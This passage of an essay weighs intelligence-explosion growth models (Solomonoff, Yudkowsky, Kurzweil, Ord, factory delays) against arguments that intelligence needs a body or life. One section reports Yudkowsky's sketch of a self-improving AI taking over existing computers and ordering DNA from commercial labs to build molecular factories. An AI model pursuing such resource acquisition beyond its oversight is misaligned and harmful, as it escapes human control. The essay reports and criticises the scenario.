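The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total. Each doubling uses up half of the remaining time, so the sum approaches four years but never passes it. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, with about a day and a half left. Infinitely many doublings fit into the four years, which is why Yudkowsky wrote that computer power "goes to infinity".

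Yudkowsky was answering Robin Hanson, who had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky thought that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any such difficulty. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

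Hanson was right to press the point about subjective years. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, researchers who doubled in speed each time would still need two years for every doubling. If each took three times as much work as the one before, the doublings would take two years, then three, then four and a half. Moore's law also describes what the whole industry achieved in two calendar years, including building factories and making chips, and that work would not go twice as fast just because a program thought twice as fast.

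### Solomonoff's growing community

Philosophers usually trace the argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, although his version relied on more researchers rather than faster ones. When he wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that building enough human-level machines to match the whole community of computer scientists would double the community, and the cost would then halve every two years. Cheaper computing would let people pay for more machine researchers, who would bring the cost down even faster.

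He put this into two equations. Let *n* be the size of the community, human and artificial, with a starting value of 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dn/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = An

The first line says that the community grows by whatever the year's money buys. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of people and machines working on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, which makes *x* double every four years if the community stays at its original size. Together the equations give

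dn/dt = A(n² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, *n* reaches infinity on a definite date. If a year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the entire human community (R = 1), it gets there in 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, so in this model a small budget delays runaway growth but doesn't prevent it.

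Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but 100 million dollars forty years later. Someone who then spent ten million dollars a year would reach the "infinity point" in about 11 years.

He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, but he did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. The continuing fall in cost was the doubtful part, since it had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

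The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do far more than *n* times the work, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to talk. Yudkowsky came to think that human science gains remarkably little from extra people. If he is right about people and Solomonoff about machines, the early stages would be slower than in the model and the later ones faster.

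### Which assumption gives which curve

The general question is how the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. Let W stand for that level. The simplest assumption is that W grows in proportion to itself:

dW/dt = cW

This is compound interest. Growth is exponential, each doubling takes as long as the last, and W is finite on every date. A small change to the exponent makes a large difference:

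dW/dt = cW^(1+e), with e above 0

Now each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. With e = 1 that is half as long, which is Yudkowsky's series. With e = 0.1 each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last. The doubling times still add up to a finite total, so W reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes two years, that date is about 30 years away instead of four. With e = 0.01 it is about 290 years away, which leaves plenty of time for something else to interrupt the process. If e is below 0, each doubling takes longer than the last.

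Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, works through several of these possibilities, using W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

| Assumption | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge yields computing power in proportion, and computing power yields new knowledge in proportion | dW/dt = cW | Exponential growth |
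| The same, while spending on computers also grows exponentially | dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W (here e is the base of natural logarithms) | Double exponential growth |
| Knowledge has an extra network effect, which rises with its logarithm | dW/dt = W + W ln W | Double exponential growth |
| Knowledge raises its own growth by a power greater than 1 | dW/dt = W^a, with a above 1 | Infinity on a finite date |

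In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The growing quantity eventually passes any finite number but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil preferred this curve partly because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and partly because he thought it fitted the historical record. By his figures, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by 2005.

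Kurzweil reaches the double exponential by two routes. In the first, the acceleration comes from growing budgets, so growth would go back to being exponential if spending levelled off, however capable the computers had become. Only the second, which relies on a network effect, has knowledge speeding up its own growth. Kurzweil took the size of that effect from an estimate of how much a network like the internet is worth to its users, which is weak support for an equation about inventing computers.

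A good fit to past data is not much of a guarantee that a curve will hold in the future, either. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the e = 1 curve to two thousand years of world population in 1960. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but the world's population was still finite a month before that date.

The same work gives the equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

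dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the level of technology and E is research effort. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ measures how much an increase in effort helps. If AI systems do all the research, so that effort rises in step with A, the exponent on A is 1 + λ − β, and e in the earlier equation is λ − β. Technology then reaches infinity in finite time if λ is larger than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, so the condition is that r is above 1. Mathematics alone cannot determine whether it is. Researchers who apply the equation to AI treat the infinity much as Solomonoff did, as the point where the model breaks down.

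### Engineers with older or newer computers

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) argues that decades of using computers to design chips have not made Moore's law self-reinforcing. It gives the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays him $500 a year. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so his income stays at $100,500. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the payments. One can tell the two situations apart by giving him $10,000 and seeing whether his income then grows faster.

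Yudkowsky applied the same test to the chip maker Intel. Suppose its engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't learn how the machines were made. He guessed that the next doubling would take nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen. The engineers' thinking and the cost of factories limited progress, and better desktop machines would change neither by much.

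Yudkowsky did not work at Intel. He offered this as a guess and invited anyone who did work there to correct him. One reader objected that engineers could not even simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines and pay for it, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. The two men were partly talking about different things, since engineers may need computers and still gain little from slightly faster ones.

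He then supposed that the engineers are uploads running on the chips they make. If *y* is the time they have experienced and their speed rises exponentially with it, then

dy/dt = e^y

where e is again the base of natural logarithms. Their speed works out as 1/(C − t), which reaches infinity at time C. Now the test gives a very different result. Hand these engineers chips from six doublings ahead, and progress by the calendar becomes 64 times as fast. Even a bad patch would pass quickly. If the technology stalled for ten years of the engineers' time while they were running at 64 times human speed, the rest of the world would wait about eight weeks.

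Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that robotics would improve at the same rate, giving the engineers equally fast hands and senses. He called the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it deals only with faster minds, not better ones. In the discussion underneath, Hanson added that a loop in which each factor promotes the next need not produce accelerating growth.

Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagree about whether Moore's law is a law about calendar years or about years of engineering work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil in 2001 why his graph showed the same steady trend even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied, off the cuff, that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Engineers working at a certain speed had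 produced the trend, so faster engineers should beat it. His account of the causes makes more sense, but history can't settle the matter, because engineers have always thought at human speed and both versions of the law therefore fit the past equally well.

### Speed, intelligence and what could go wrong

Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, and shows how much faster intelligence could grow if both happened together. Suppose each generation of machines takes two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After 49 generations, the machines would be a hundred times as intelligent, though it is unclear exactly what that means. This would take 98 calendar years if their speed stayed constant, but less than four if it doubled with each generation.

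His argument first requires human-level AI, and he offers two reasons to expect it. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. To go beyond the human level, AI has to come from what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Machine learning probably qualifies, but ordinary reproduction and uploading by itself do not. Better sex does not produce more intelligent children, and a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain.

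The argument then depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, and each later gain were half the one before, the machines would never get more than about 21% above where they began. Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. But other people were working towards computers at the same time, so the example probably exaggerates what Turing's extra intelligence contributed.

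Chalmers sorts the things that could defeat the argument into three groups:

- Structural obstacles would stop the process of improvement from sustaining itself. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles would keep the explosion narrow. Programming ability might soar without bringing much improvement in science, or in making peace.
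- Manifestation obstacles are the "defeaters" he allows for in his premises. He divides them into matters of circumstance, such as a war or a shortage of energy, and matters of motive, as when governments ban the work or the machines see no benefit in creating successors.

He considers motivational obstacles the most likely. He grants that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but expects there to be enough energy for many generations of machines. He doesn't list the time it takes to manufacture a chip as an obstacle. This omission hardly matters to his argument, since he allows decades for each step and a slow factory could easily fit into that time. Slow manufacturing is a much more serious problem for the four-year version of the argument.

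### What the engineers would notice

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers how this acceleration would look from inside and outside a virtual world full of intelligent programs. If faster computers sped up both the minds and their surroundings, the inhabitants would notice no change within their world, because their clocks would speed up as much as their thoughts. If they looked out at the physical world, they would see it slow down until it almost stopped. Outsiders would watch the virtual society speed up until they could no longer follow it, and after that it might look to them like noise. So there could be a speed explosion that nobody, inside or outside, experiences as an explosion of intelligence.

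If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, the minds can think longer about each observation, but they get less new information relative to how much they think. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

He also gives a reason to be careful with graphs of intelligence. Suppose a chess program's score, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. We could equally well measure its skill as 1/(1 − I). On that scale, a program that goes from 0.99 to 0.999 jumps from 100 to 1,000, and perfect play is infinite. The program gets only slightly better, and the infinity comes entirely from the choice of scale. Computing speed has a natural unit, so it avoids this problem, which is one advantage of the narrower argument.

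Hutter's virtual world is a useful idealisation, but chip engineers in it would still depend on the physical world. As Hutter says, robots in factories would have to make the new computers, and those factories would seem slower to the engineers as the engineers sped up. Engineers running 1,024 times as fast as people would experience a six-month wait for new chips as 512 years.

### A six-month factory delay

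A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. It keeps Yudkowsky's assumption that each doubling takes two subjective years of design, but adds six months in a factory before the new chips arrive. It also assumes that the engineers can't begin the next design until they have the chips. The figures do not come from a real factory.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Design time | Total without the factory | Total with the factory |
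|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3rd | 8 times | 6 months | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| 4th | 16 times | 3 months | 3.75 years | 5.75 years |
| 5th | 32 times | 6.5 weeks | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 1.4 days | 4 years | 9 years |

Ten doublings take about nine years instead of four. More importantly, growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. By the tenth doubling, design takes hardly any time, and the factory's six months make up almost the whole interval. From then on, growth is exponential, with one doubling every six months.

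Speed would still quadruple every year, whereas a doubling every two years adds only about 41% a year. IEET's defence of the intelligence explosion counts a rise to between a hundred and a thousand times human intelligence as an explosion, and would accept even a century-long climb as one of sorts. If speed were all that mattered, nine years would easily qualify. But the final pace depends entirely on the factory delay. If that were two years instead of six months, the machines would end up doubling their speed every two years, no faster than the human engineers managed.

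The illustration may understate the acceleration. Once the engineers are 16 times as fast as people, they do eight years of work in each six-month wait, enough to design four doublings ahead. If they could skip the chips in between, the next chips the factory made would be 16 times faster again, and the engineers would do 128 years of work in the following wait. Growth would then be much faster than exponential. Whether they could skip generations depends on how much engineers learn from making each one, and Solomonoff's history of vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits suggests that they learn a good deal.

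Even then, growth would not become infinite on a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that if this time stays fixed, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvements get. If it shrinks towards zero quickly enough, even a fixed improvement in each generation makes growth infinite in finite time. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, which people often neglect. Kurzweil's double exponential is an example, as is the growth produced by the engineers who skip generations.

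### Faster manufacture

Believers in an intelligence explosion answer that clever machines would improve the factories too. IEET argues that research today is limited by a shortage of scientists, not by the speed of physical processes. Companies complain that skilled staff are scarce and expensive, and it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had also reached the physical limit on how fast they can run experiments. For example, a superhuman researcher might not wait for a silicon crystal to grow if a small, cleverly designed experiment could give the same information sooner.

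Yudkowsky supports the same view by pointing out that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that equipment is not what limits their progress. In astronomy and particle physics, however, machine time is scarce, so thinking faster would mainly make researchers more frustrated.

Both arguments describe laboratories staffed by people who think at human speed. The reasoning behind Amdahl's law applies here too. Once the thinking becomes a thousand times as fast, even a short wait for equipment takes up most of a project's time. Equipment that doesn't hold up research now could become the main obstacle early in a speed explosion.

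By 2013 Yudkowsky had dropped the argument he made at seventeen. He no longer expected Moore's law to matter much, because Intel-style factories are too slow and a self-improving AI would do better to rewrite its software or take over more existing computers. He suggested that waiting for new tools might keep an intelligence explosion slow, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction needed them to keep growing, so its intensity doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough by themselves to sustain the same growth per generation, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

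He did not think it would do so for long, because a rational agent would put its effort into whatever was holding it back. He sketched a shortcut in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the structures of a great many natural proteins, but this has not led to molecular factories. That suggests protein folding was not the only difficult step, though it doesn't refute him, since he was imagining a superintelligence and designing a working machine is harder than predicting a protein's shape.

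The idea of manufacturing with tiny machines predates Yudkowsky's version. In the essay where he proposed replacing the brain, Minsky calculated that a million construction machines, each placing a thousand parts a second, could assemble a trillion-part copy in minutes. He also imagined a general-purpose assembler that works on the scale of atoms and takes a week to copy itself. Because each copy also copies itself, the number doubles every week and reaches 2³⁰, or just over a billion, after 30 weeks. Minsky thought people could grow fields of these micro-factories much as they grow trees, and that the factories could build solar collectors to power themselves.

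Nobody has built an assembler of this kind. If one could build new computers in a week, the ten doublings in the illustration would take about four years and ten weeks, barely longer than if building them took no time. Growth would then settle at one doubling a week. For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, each generation of assemblers would have to work faster than the last, without end. Even then, a billion assemblers would need a billion times as much material and energy as one.

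## The case that intelligence depends on a living body

Every growth curve in the argument for self-improving hardware begins with machines that already think as well as engineers. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists doubt that a machine could get that far without a body, or even without being in some sense alive. They make three different claims, which people often run together:

- Thought requires a body that senses and acts.
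- Purpose, and a sense of what matters in a situation, requires a system that has to keep itself in existence.
- Consciousness requires life.

The first two would limit what a machine could do, but the third would not, at least not directly, because a machine might design excellent processors without any experience of doing so.

### Dreyfus on relevance

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained that thinkers since Plato had treated the body as an obstacle to reason, and that AI researchers had inherited this view. Computers of the time did well at logic, supposedly the highest human ability, and badly at things people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. Dreyfus suspected that the "higher" abilities grow out of the "lower" ones and depend on them for guidance.

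He argued that people understand the parts of a scene through the whole. If you think an apple is made of wax, the haze on its skin looks like dust, but if you think it is fresh, the same haze looks like moisture. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first. The mouthful makes sense only once they find the right expectation, and they try "milk" before "petrol" because they are in the middle of a meal. Programs instead started with the parts, combining a fixed list of features by rules. Speech recognition programs could distinguish somewhere between 20 and 100 sound patterns before the categories crowded together and the method failed.

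Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus traced these flexible expectations to the body. A person learns to feel silk by learning how to move a hand across it. Bodily needs also determine what is worth noticing. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland had called drives such as hunger "parochial", because one could imagine an intelligent system without them. Dreyfus answered that a machine with a list of goals has to keep consulting the list, whereas a person's concerns shape what they see. Human needs also start out vague. A man who falls in love, for example, comes to need a particular woman he did not need before.

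*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) restates the difficulty as one of relevance. Minsky had hoped to give computers common sense by storing a few million facts, but a program also has to identify which facts are relevant in a given situation. Minsky's solution was the "frame", a description of a typical situation, such as a birthday party, that lists the facts that normally matter there. But the program must first recognise that the situation is a birthday party, which takes another frame, and so on without end. Dreyfus also gave the example of betting on a horse race, where the horse's age and record usually matter, but on some days the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.

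Much of Dreyfus's criticism of the programs of his day was right. He saw that explicit rules would fail, but he was too quick to assume that only a creature with a body could do without them. Neural networks that learn from examples now interpret each word in light of the words around it, without a list of rules and without bodily needs such as hunger.

Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial embodied agent from parts sufficiently like human ones. By 2007 he was praising the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had modelled how a rabbit's brain learns which smells matter and had run the model on a digital computer. Dreyfus thought the remaining obstacle was that a program with human-like intelligence would need a detailed model of a body very like ours, with our pains, pleasures, ways of moving and cultural background. He dismissed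 the idea of supercomputers containing such models as the product of "wild imaginations" like Kurzweil's.

But Dreyfus was describing what a machine would need to act intelligently in the everyday human world. An AI that designs chips needs a good sense of what matters in chip design, and it is much less obvious that this depends on having had a body.

Some of Dreyfus's evidence was also about slow computers. The AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Four years later, Dreyfus stood by the worry, pointing out that all the calculations have to finish before the ball arrives, but robots have since learned to play.

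The sociologist Harry Collins (2004) offers what may be the most useful reply in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*. He agrees that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, since a species that never sat down would hardly have a word for "chair". But he thinks an individual can learn that language without having such a body. If so, a system could learn a language from human writing without a body of its own, even though people needed bodies to produce that language. It would still lack practical knowledge that nobody has ever put into words.

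### Brooks's robots

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued that the design of computers had shaped AI researchers' picture of thought, and that biological intelligence is completely different. A conventional robot built an internal model of a room, planned a route through the model and then set off, so the plan could fail if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. Brooks's robots used the world, in his phrase, "as its own best model", repeatedly checking their sensors and reacting to what they found.

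Brooks thought that higher intellect depended on perception and movement, so he began with machines about as clever as insects. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* popularised this view and contrasted it with the "fantasy of a pure disembodied intelligence" and the belief that a mind can move from one physical form to another. Kelly argued that anyone who wanted to stop a mind from emerging should detach it from its body.

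The usual objection is that we can't learn much about how engineers think by studying insects. In lecture notes on *Brooks* (2003), Rapaport points out that memory, reasoning and learning from what other people tell us all require concepts, and therefore some internal representation. Brooks later protested that he had never ruled out representation altogether. According to *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the idea, he allowed his robots partial models of the world. Robots would need such models to design hardware, because they couldn't use the world as its own model when choosing between processors that nobody has built.

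Oren Etzioni answered Brooks more directly in *Intelligence without Robots*. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but said that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments in it are cheaper. A program there can issue a command, read the error message and try something else, which is a kind of sensing and acting. I think he is right, so the first claim does little to weaken the transhumanist case. Feedback from outside the mind is very useful, and perhaps necessary, but it doesn't have to come through arms and eyes.

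A body is useful for work in the physical world, and a machine could have one. Evolution produced walking before mathematics, but that doesn't mean every designer has to follow the same order.

Brooks's own humanoid robot, Cog, had a body, but that was not enough either. By Dreyfus's account, Cog achieved none of its goals and was in a museum by 2007. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on it with Brooks, blamed a shortage of graduate students. Brooks wondered whether living systems had some essential feature that nobody yet understood and that artificial systems completely lacked.

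### Having something to lose

Evan Thompson set out the position of the enactive school in philosophy and biology at length in *Mind in Life* (2007). He starts from the fact that a living thing must keep rebuilding itself or fall apart, which makes its surroundings good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food only because organisms such as bacteria need it. Thompson calls the activity of finding such significance in the world "sense-making" and regards it as the root of mind.

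Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life as Plasmas* that an environment begins to mean something to a system once the system can change its behaviour to stay in existence. A bacterium crosses this threshold because it can sense a chemical gradient, tumble, and swim off in another direction, whereas a candle flame sustains its own burning but cannot do anything differently when conditions get worse.

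A computer simulation of a bacterium seems to lack any such stake. Its operator can pause it for a year and then resume it without bringing the simulated creature any closer to dissolving. Hinrichs and colleagues contrast it with a dusty plasma, a cloud of charged grains in ionised gas. The grains form strings and helices that help channel the flow of gas, and the flow holds the grains together. When the flow stops, the structures fall apart at once.

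The plasma is not alive, and nobody involved says it is, but by their criteria it meets every physical condition for minimal autonomy. In the laboratory it depends on an external voltage, so it isn't fully self-sustaining. Even on this view, then, the necessary conditions are physical, not strictly biological. They are also far from sufficient for intelligence, since the plasma meets them and has none.

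Being able to pause a process and restart it doesn't show that nothing is at stake while it runs. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, and tardigrades, which are tiny animals, survive drying out with their metabolism almost stopped.

A functionalist can accept that bacteria get their purposes from the need to survive and still ask why every purpose must come from there. A chess program pursues checkmate very well even though losing does it no harm. Thompson's allies would say that the purpose belongs to the programmer, and they may be right, but the program still wins. The need to eat may explain why an engineer goes to work, but it doesn't determine which circuit layout is best.

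The enactive argument may show that a system must maintain itself to have purposes of its own, but it is much less convincing as an argument about ability. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026) cites a recent overview that found no virtual system meeting the full requirements of life, which include self-production and open-ended adaptation. If capable thought depended on those requirements, existing software ought to be much less capable than it is. Self-maintenance would still be useful in a machine that had to run for years without supervision, which might well benefit from something like hunger.

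### Hinton's mortal computation

A more practical reason to tie a mind to its body is that it might save a great deal of energy. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm. When learning makes use of the unknown peculiarities of one piece of hardware, the learned settings are "only useful for that specific hardware instance" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024), so the computation dies with the device. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that another machine can run it after the first one breaks.

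Suppose two cheap analogue chips each contain a connection that should double a signal. Because manufacturing is imprecise, the first chip's connection delivers only 80% of whatever strength it is set to, and the second chip's delivers 125%. Nobody has measured either error. Each chip is trained until it doubles the signal correctly, which leaves the first with a strength of 2.5 and the second with 1.6. If somebody then copies the 2.5 to the second chip, that chip multiplies the signal by 3.125, which is more than 50% too much. This would be easy to correct for one connection, but with billions of them, each with its own odd behaviour, the settings learned on the first chip are of little use on any other.

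Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise fabrication so that physically different machines will all follow instructions exactly. A machine that learns what to do could instead use very low-power analogue circuits and learn to work around their faults, as a brain presumably does. It would need a learning procedure that works without an accurate description of the circuits. Hinton says that no procedure yet found for analogue hardware scales nearly as well as backpropagation, the standard method for digital networks.

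Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, add a second source of savings. In a conventional computer, the processor and the main memory are separate, and moving data between them takes nearly 100 times as much energy as doing the arithmetic. If a chip fetched every number afresh, then for each unit of energy spent on arithmetic it would spend about 100 on transport, and removing the transport would save 99% of the total. Real chips save some of this already by reusing the numbers they fetch. Physics sets a minimum as well. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least

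E = k_B T ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than present computers use.

Hinton's way of saving energy requires software that cannot outlive its hardware. Engineers can save energy in a separate way, by putting arithmetic and memory in the same place on a digital chip, and still copy the software to another chip.

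A mortal machine can pass on what it has learned only by teaching a younger machine, which has to imitate its outputs until it gets them right. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". Identical copies of a digital model, by contrast, can pool what they learn. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and he concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than the biological kind.

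Geoffrey Hinton, who coined the term "mortal computation", therefore expects immortal computation to do better, at least at learning. He argues for a trade-off between hardware that uses little energy and hardware whose knowledge can be copied to other machines. Brains lost nothing by evolving to use little energy, because evolution had no way to copy them anyway. A company with enough electricity can use the hardware that allows copying.

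It is also unclear whether mortal computation goes beyond what a digital computer can do. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the first, mortal computation is ordinary computation whose details the programmer doesn't know, and someone who measured the device thoroughly enough could simulate it. On the second, it uses physical properties that the usual theory of computation doesn't cover. The second reading would be a serious problem for substrate independence, but Kleiner acknowledges that nobody yet has a positive definition of such computation.

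### Machines that would look after themselves

Hinton treats mortality as a price worth considering. Alexander Ororbia, a computer scientist, and Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, think it could be part of what makes a system intelligent. They build on Friston's free energy principle, which describes anything that persists as keeping itself within a limited range of states by reducing the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. From this they develop a definition of a mortal computer, with five conditions:

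1. It has a definite physical form, with a boundary through which it senses and acts and an internal structure that models its surroundings.
2. It has basic needs, such as avoiding overheating, which lead it to seek resources.
3. It regulates itself to meet those needs, through something like an artificial metabolism.
4. It interprets its situation, learns, and alters its own structure, all according to the free energy principle.
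5. Its designers develop the software and the hardware together, so that the machine can physically carry out all of this.

The simplest mortal computers correct disturbances after they happen. More advanced ones adjust in anticipation, and the most advanced also repair and reproduce themselves. Ororbia and Friston suggest that a machine of the last kind would be an ideal candidate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

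Their examples show that the programme isn't restricted to living tissue. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an electromechanical device called the homeostat to keep a quantity within set limits. When the quantity strayed, the device switched from one internal arrangement to another until one worked. It could also adapt to some kinds of damage. Xenobots, made from frog cells, heal themselves and can push small loads. Neurons grown in a dish have learned to play the video game Pong.

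None of these examples is close to designing a processor. They show that self-maintenance can exist without much intelligence, but not that intelligence requires self-maintenance. The free energy principle doesn't show this either, because it is meant to apply to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and the world for long enough, whether or not it is intelligent. Ororbia and Friston themselves say only that AGI "may" need mortal computation, and they end by calling it one possible key.

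If intelligence depends on a living, mortal body, machines could still become intelligent, but the transhumanist forecast would face a serious problem. Most of the software advantages that Bostrom and Sotala listed depend on copying. A mortal machine would have no backups and no fresh snapshot to return to when it got tired. It could not become a million engineers overnight, because each new engineer would need its own body and its own education. Moravec's cheap multitude of machine researchers would be much more like a human profession.

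### Biological computationalism

In 2025, the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a position they called biological computationalism, which Milinkovic (2026) summarizes in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*. They argue that brains compute, but differently from ordinary computers in three ways. First, discrete events, such as the firing of a neuron, continually shape and are shaped by continuous quantities, such as voltages and chemical gradients. Second, software and hardware can't be cleanly separated, because causes run through every scale from ion channels to the whole brain, so changing the "implementation" changes the computation. Third, the brain's limited energy supply influences what it can represent and how it learns.

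Milinkovic sums this up as "the algorithm is the substrate". If that is true, nobody can separate the pattern from a brain and run it on something else, and premise 1 of the transhumanist argument fails, at least for brains. He does not insist on carbon, so a machine made of other materials might qualify if it were organised in the same way.

Functionalists accept that brains are messy. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Life a Form of Computation?* argues that biological computing is still computing. It uses randomness, for instance, but computers can do that too, and Alan Turing wanted a random number instruction in the Ferranti Mark I of 1951. Continuous quantities need not be a barrier either. A digital simulation can follow a voltage more finely than the brain's own noise, and any detail smaller than the noise can hardly be essential to thinking. Brains may lack tidy layers simply because evolution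 alters what is already there, and no engineer needs to understand the result.

A simulated calculation gives the right answer, and designing a chip is more like calculating than like a storm. This is a reply to the common objection that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

The theory is a bigger problem for uploading. If ion channels and electric fields are part of the computation, an upload has to include them, and Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could be far too low. An AI that was never a copy of a brain doesn't have this problem, and Milinkovic grants that digital systems can become more capable. Austin Burgess, who covered the work for The Debrief, notes that the 2025 paper is purely theoretical.

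Milinkovic and Aru were writing mainly about consciousness, where the idea has many sympathisers. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, separates whether AI can be conscious from whether it can be intelligent, and argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. A keynote abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference (ESPP, 2026) likewise holds that in living, conscious beings a part's role cannot be fully separated from the material it is made of. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* gives the functionalist answer that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) asks why consciousness should differ in this respect from other things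 the body does, such as controlling movement. The dispute matters a great deal to anyone hoping to survive as an upload, but we could not infer from either answer how good a machine could become at engineering.

### Hayles on information without a body

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes reading Moravec's dream of a robot surgeon transferring a mind to a computer, and finding it a nightmare. She asks how information "lost its body" and why anyone found it natural to think of a mind as separable from matter.

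Part of Hayles's answer concerns the definition of information. In the 1940s Claude Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable it was among the possible messages, regardless of its meaning or medium. This suited telephone engineers, who needed a measure that worked for every call on every line. The physicist Donald MacKay proposed measuring the change a message makes in the person who receives it. His measure included meaning and the receiver's body, but it was much harder to calculate, and Shannon's prevailed. Hayles argues that people then mistook a useful simplification for a fact about the world, and began to treat pattern as more real than the material it was in. She objected to the fantasy of unlimited power and disembodied immortality that often came with technology and the posthuman, not to either of them as such.

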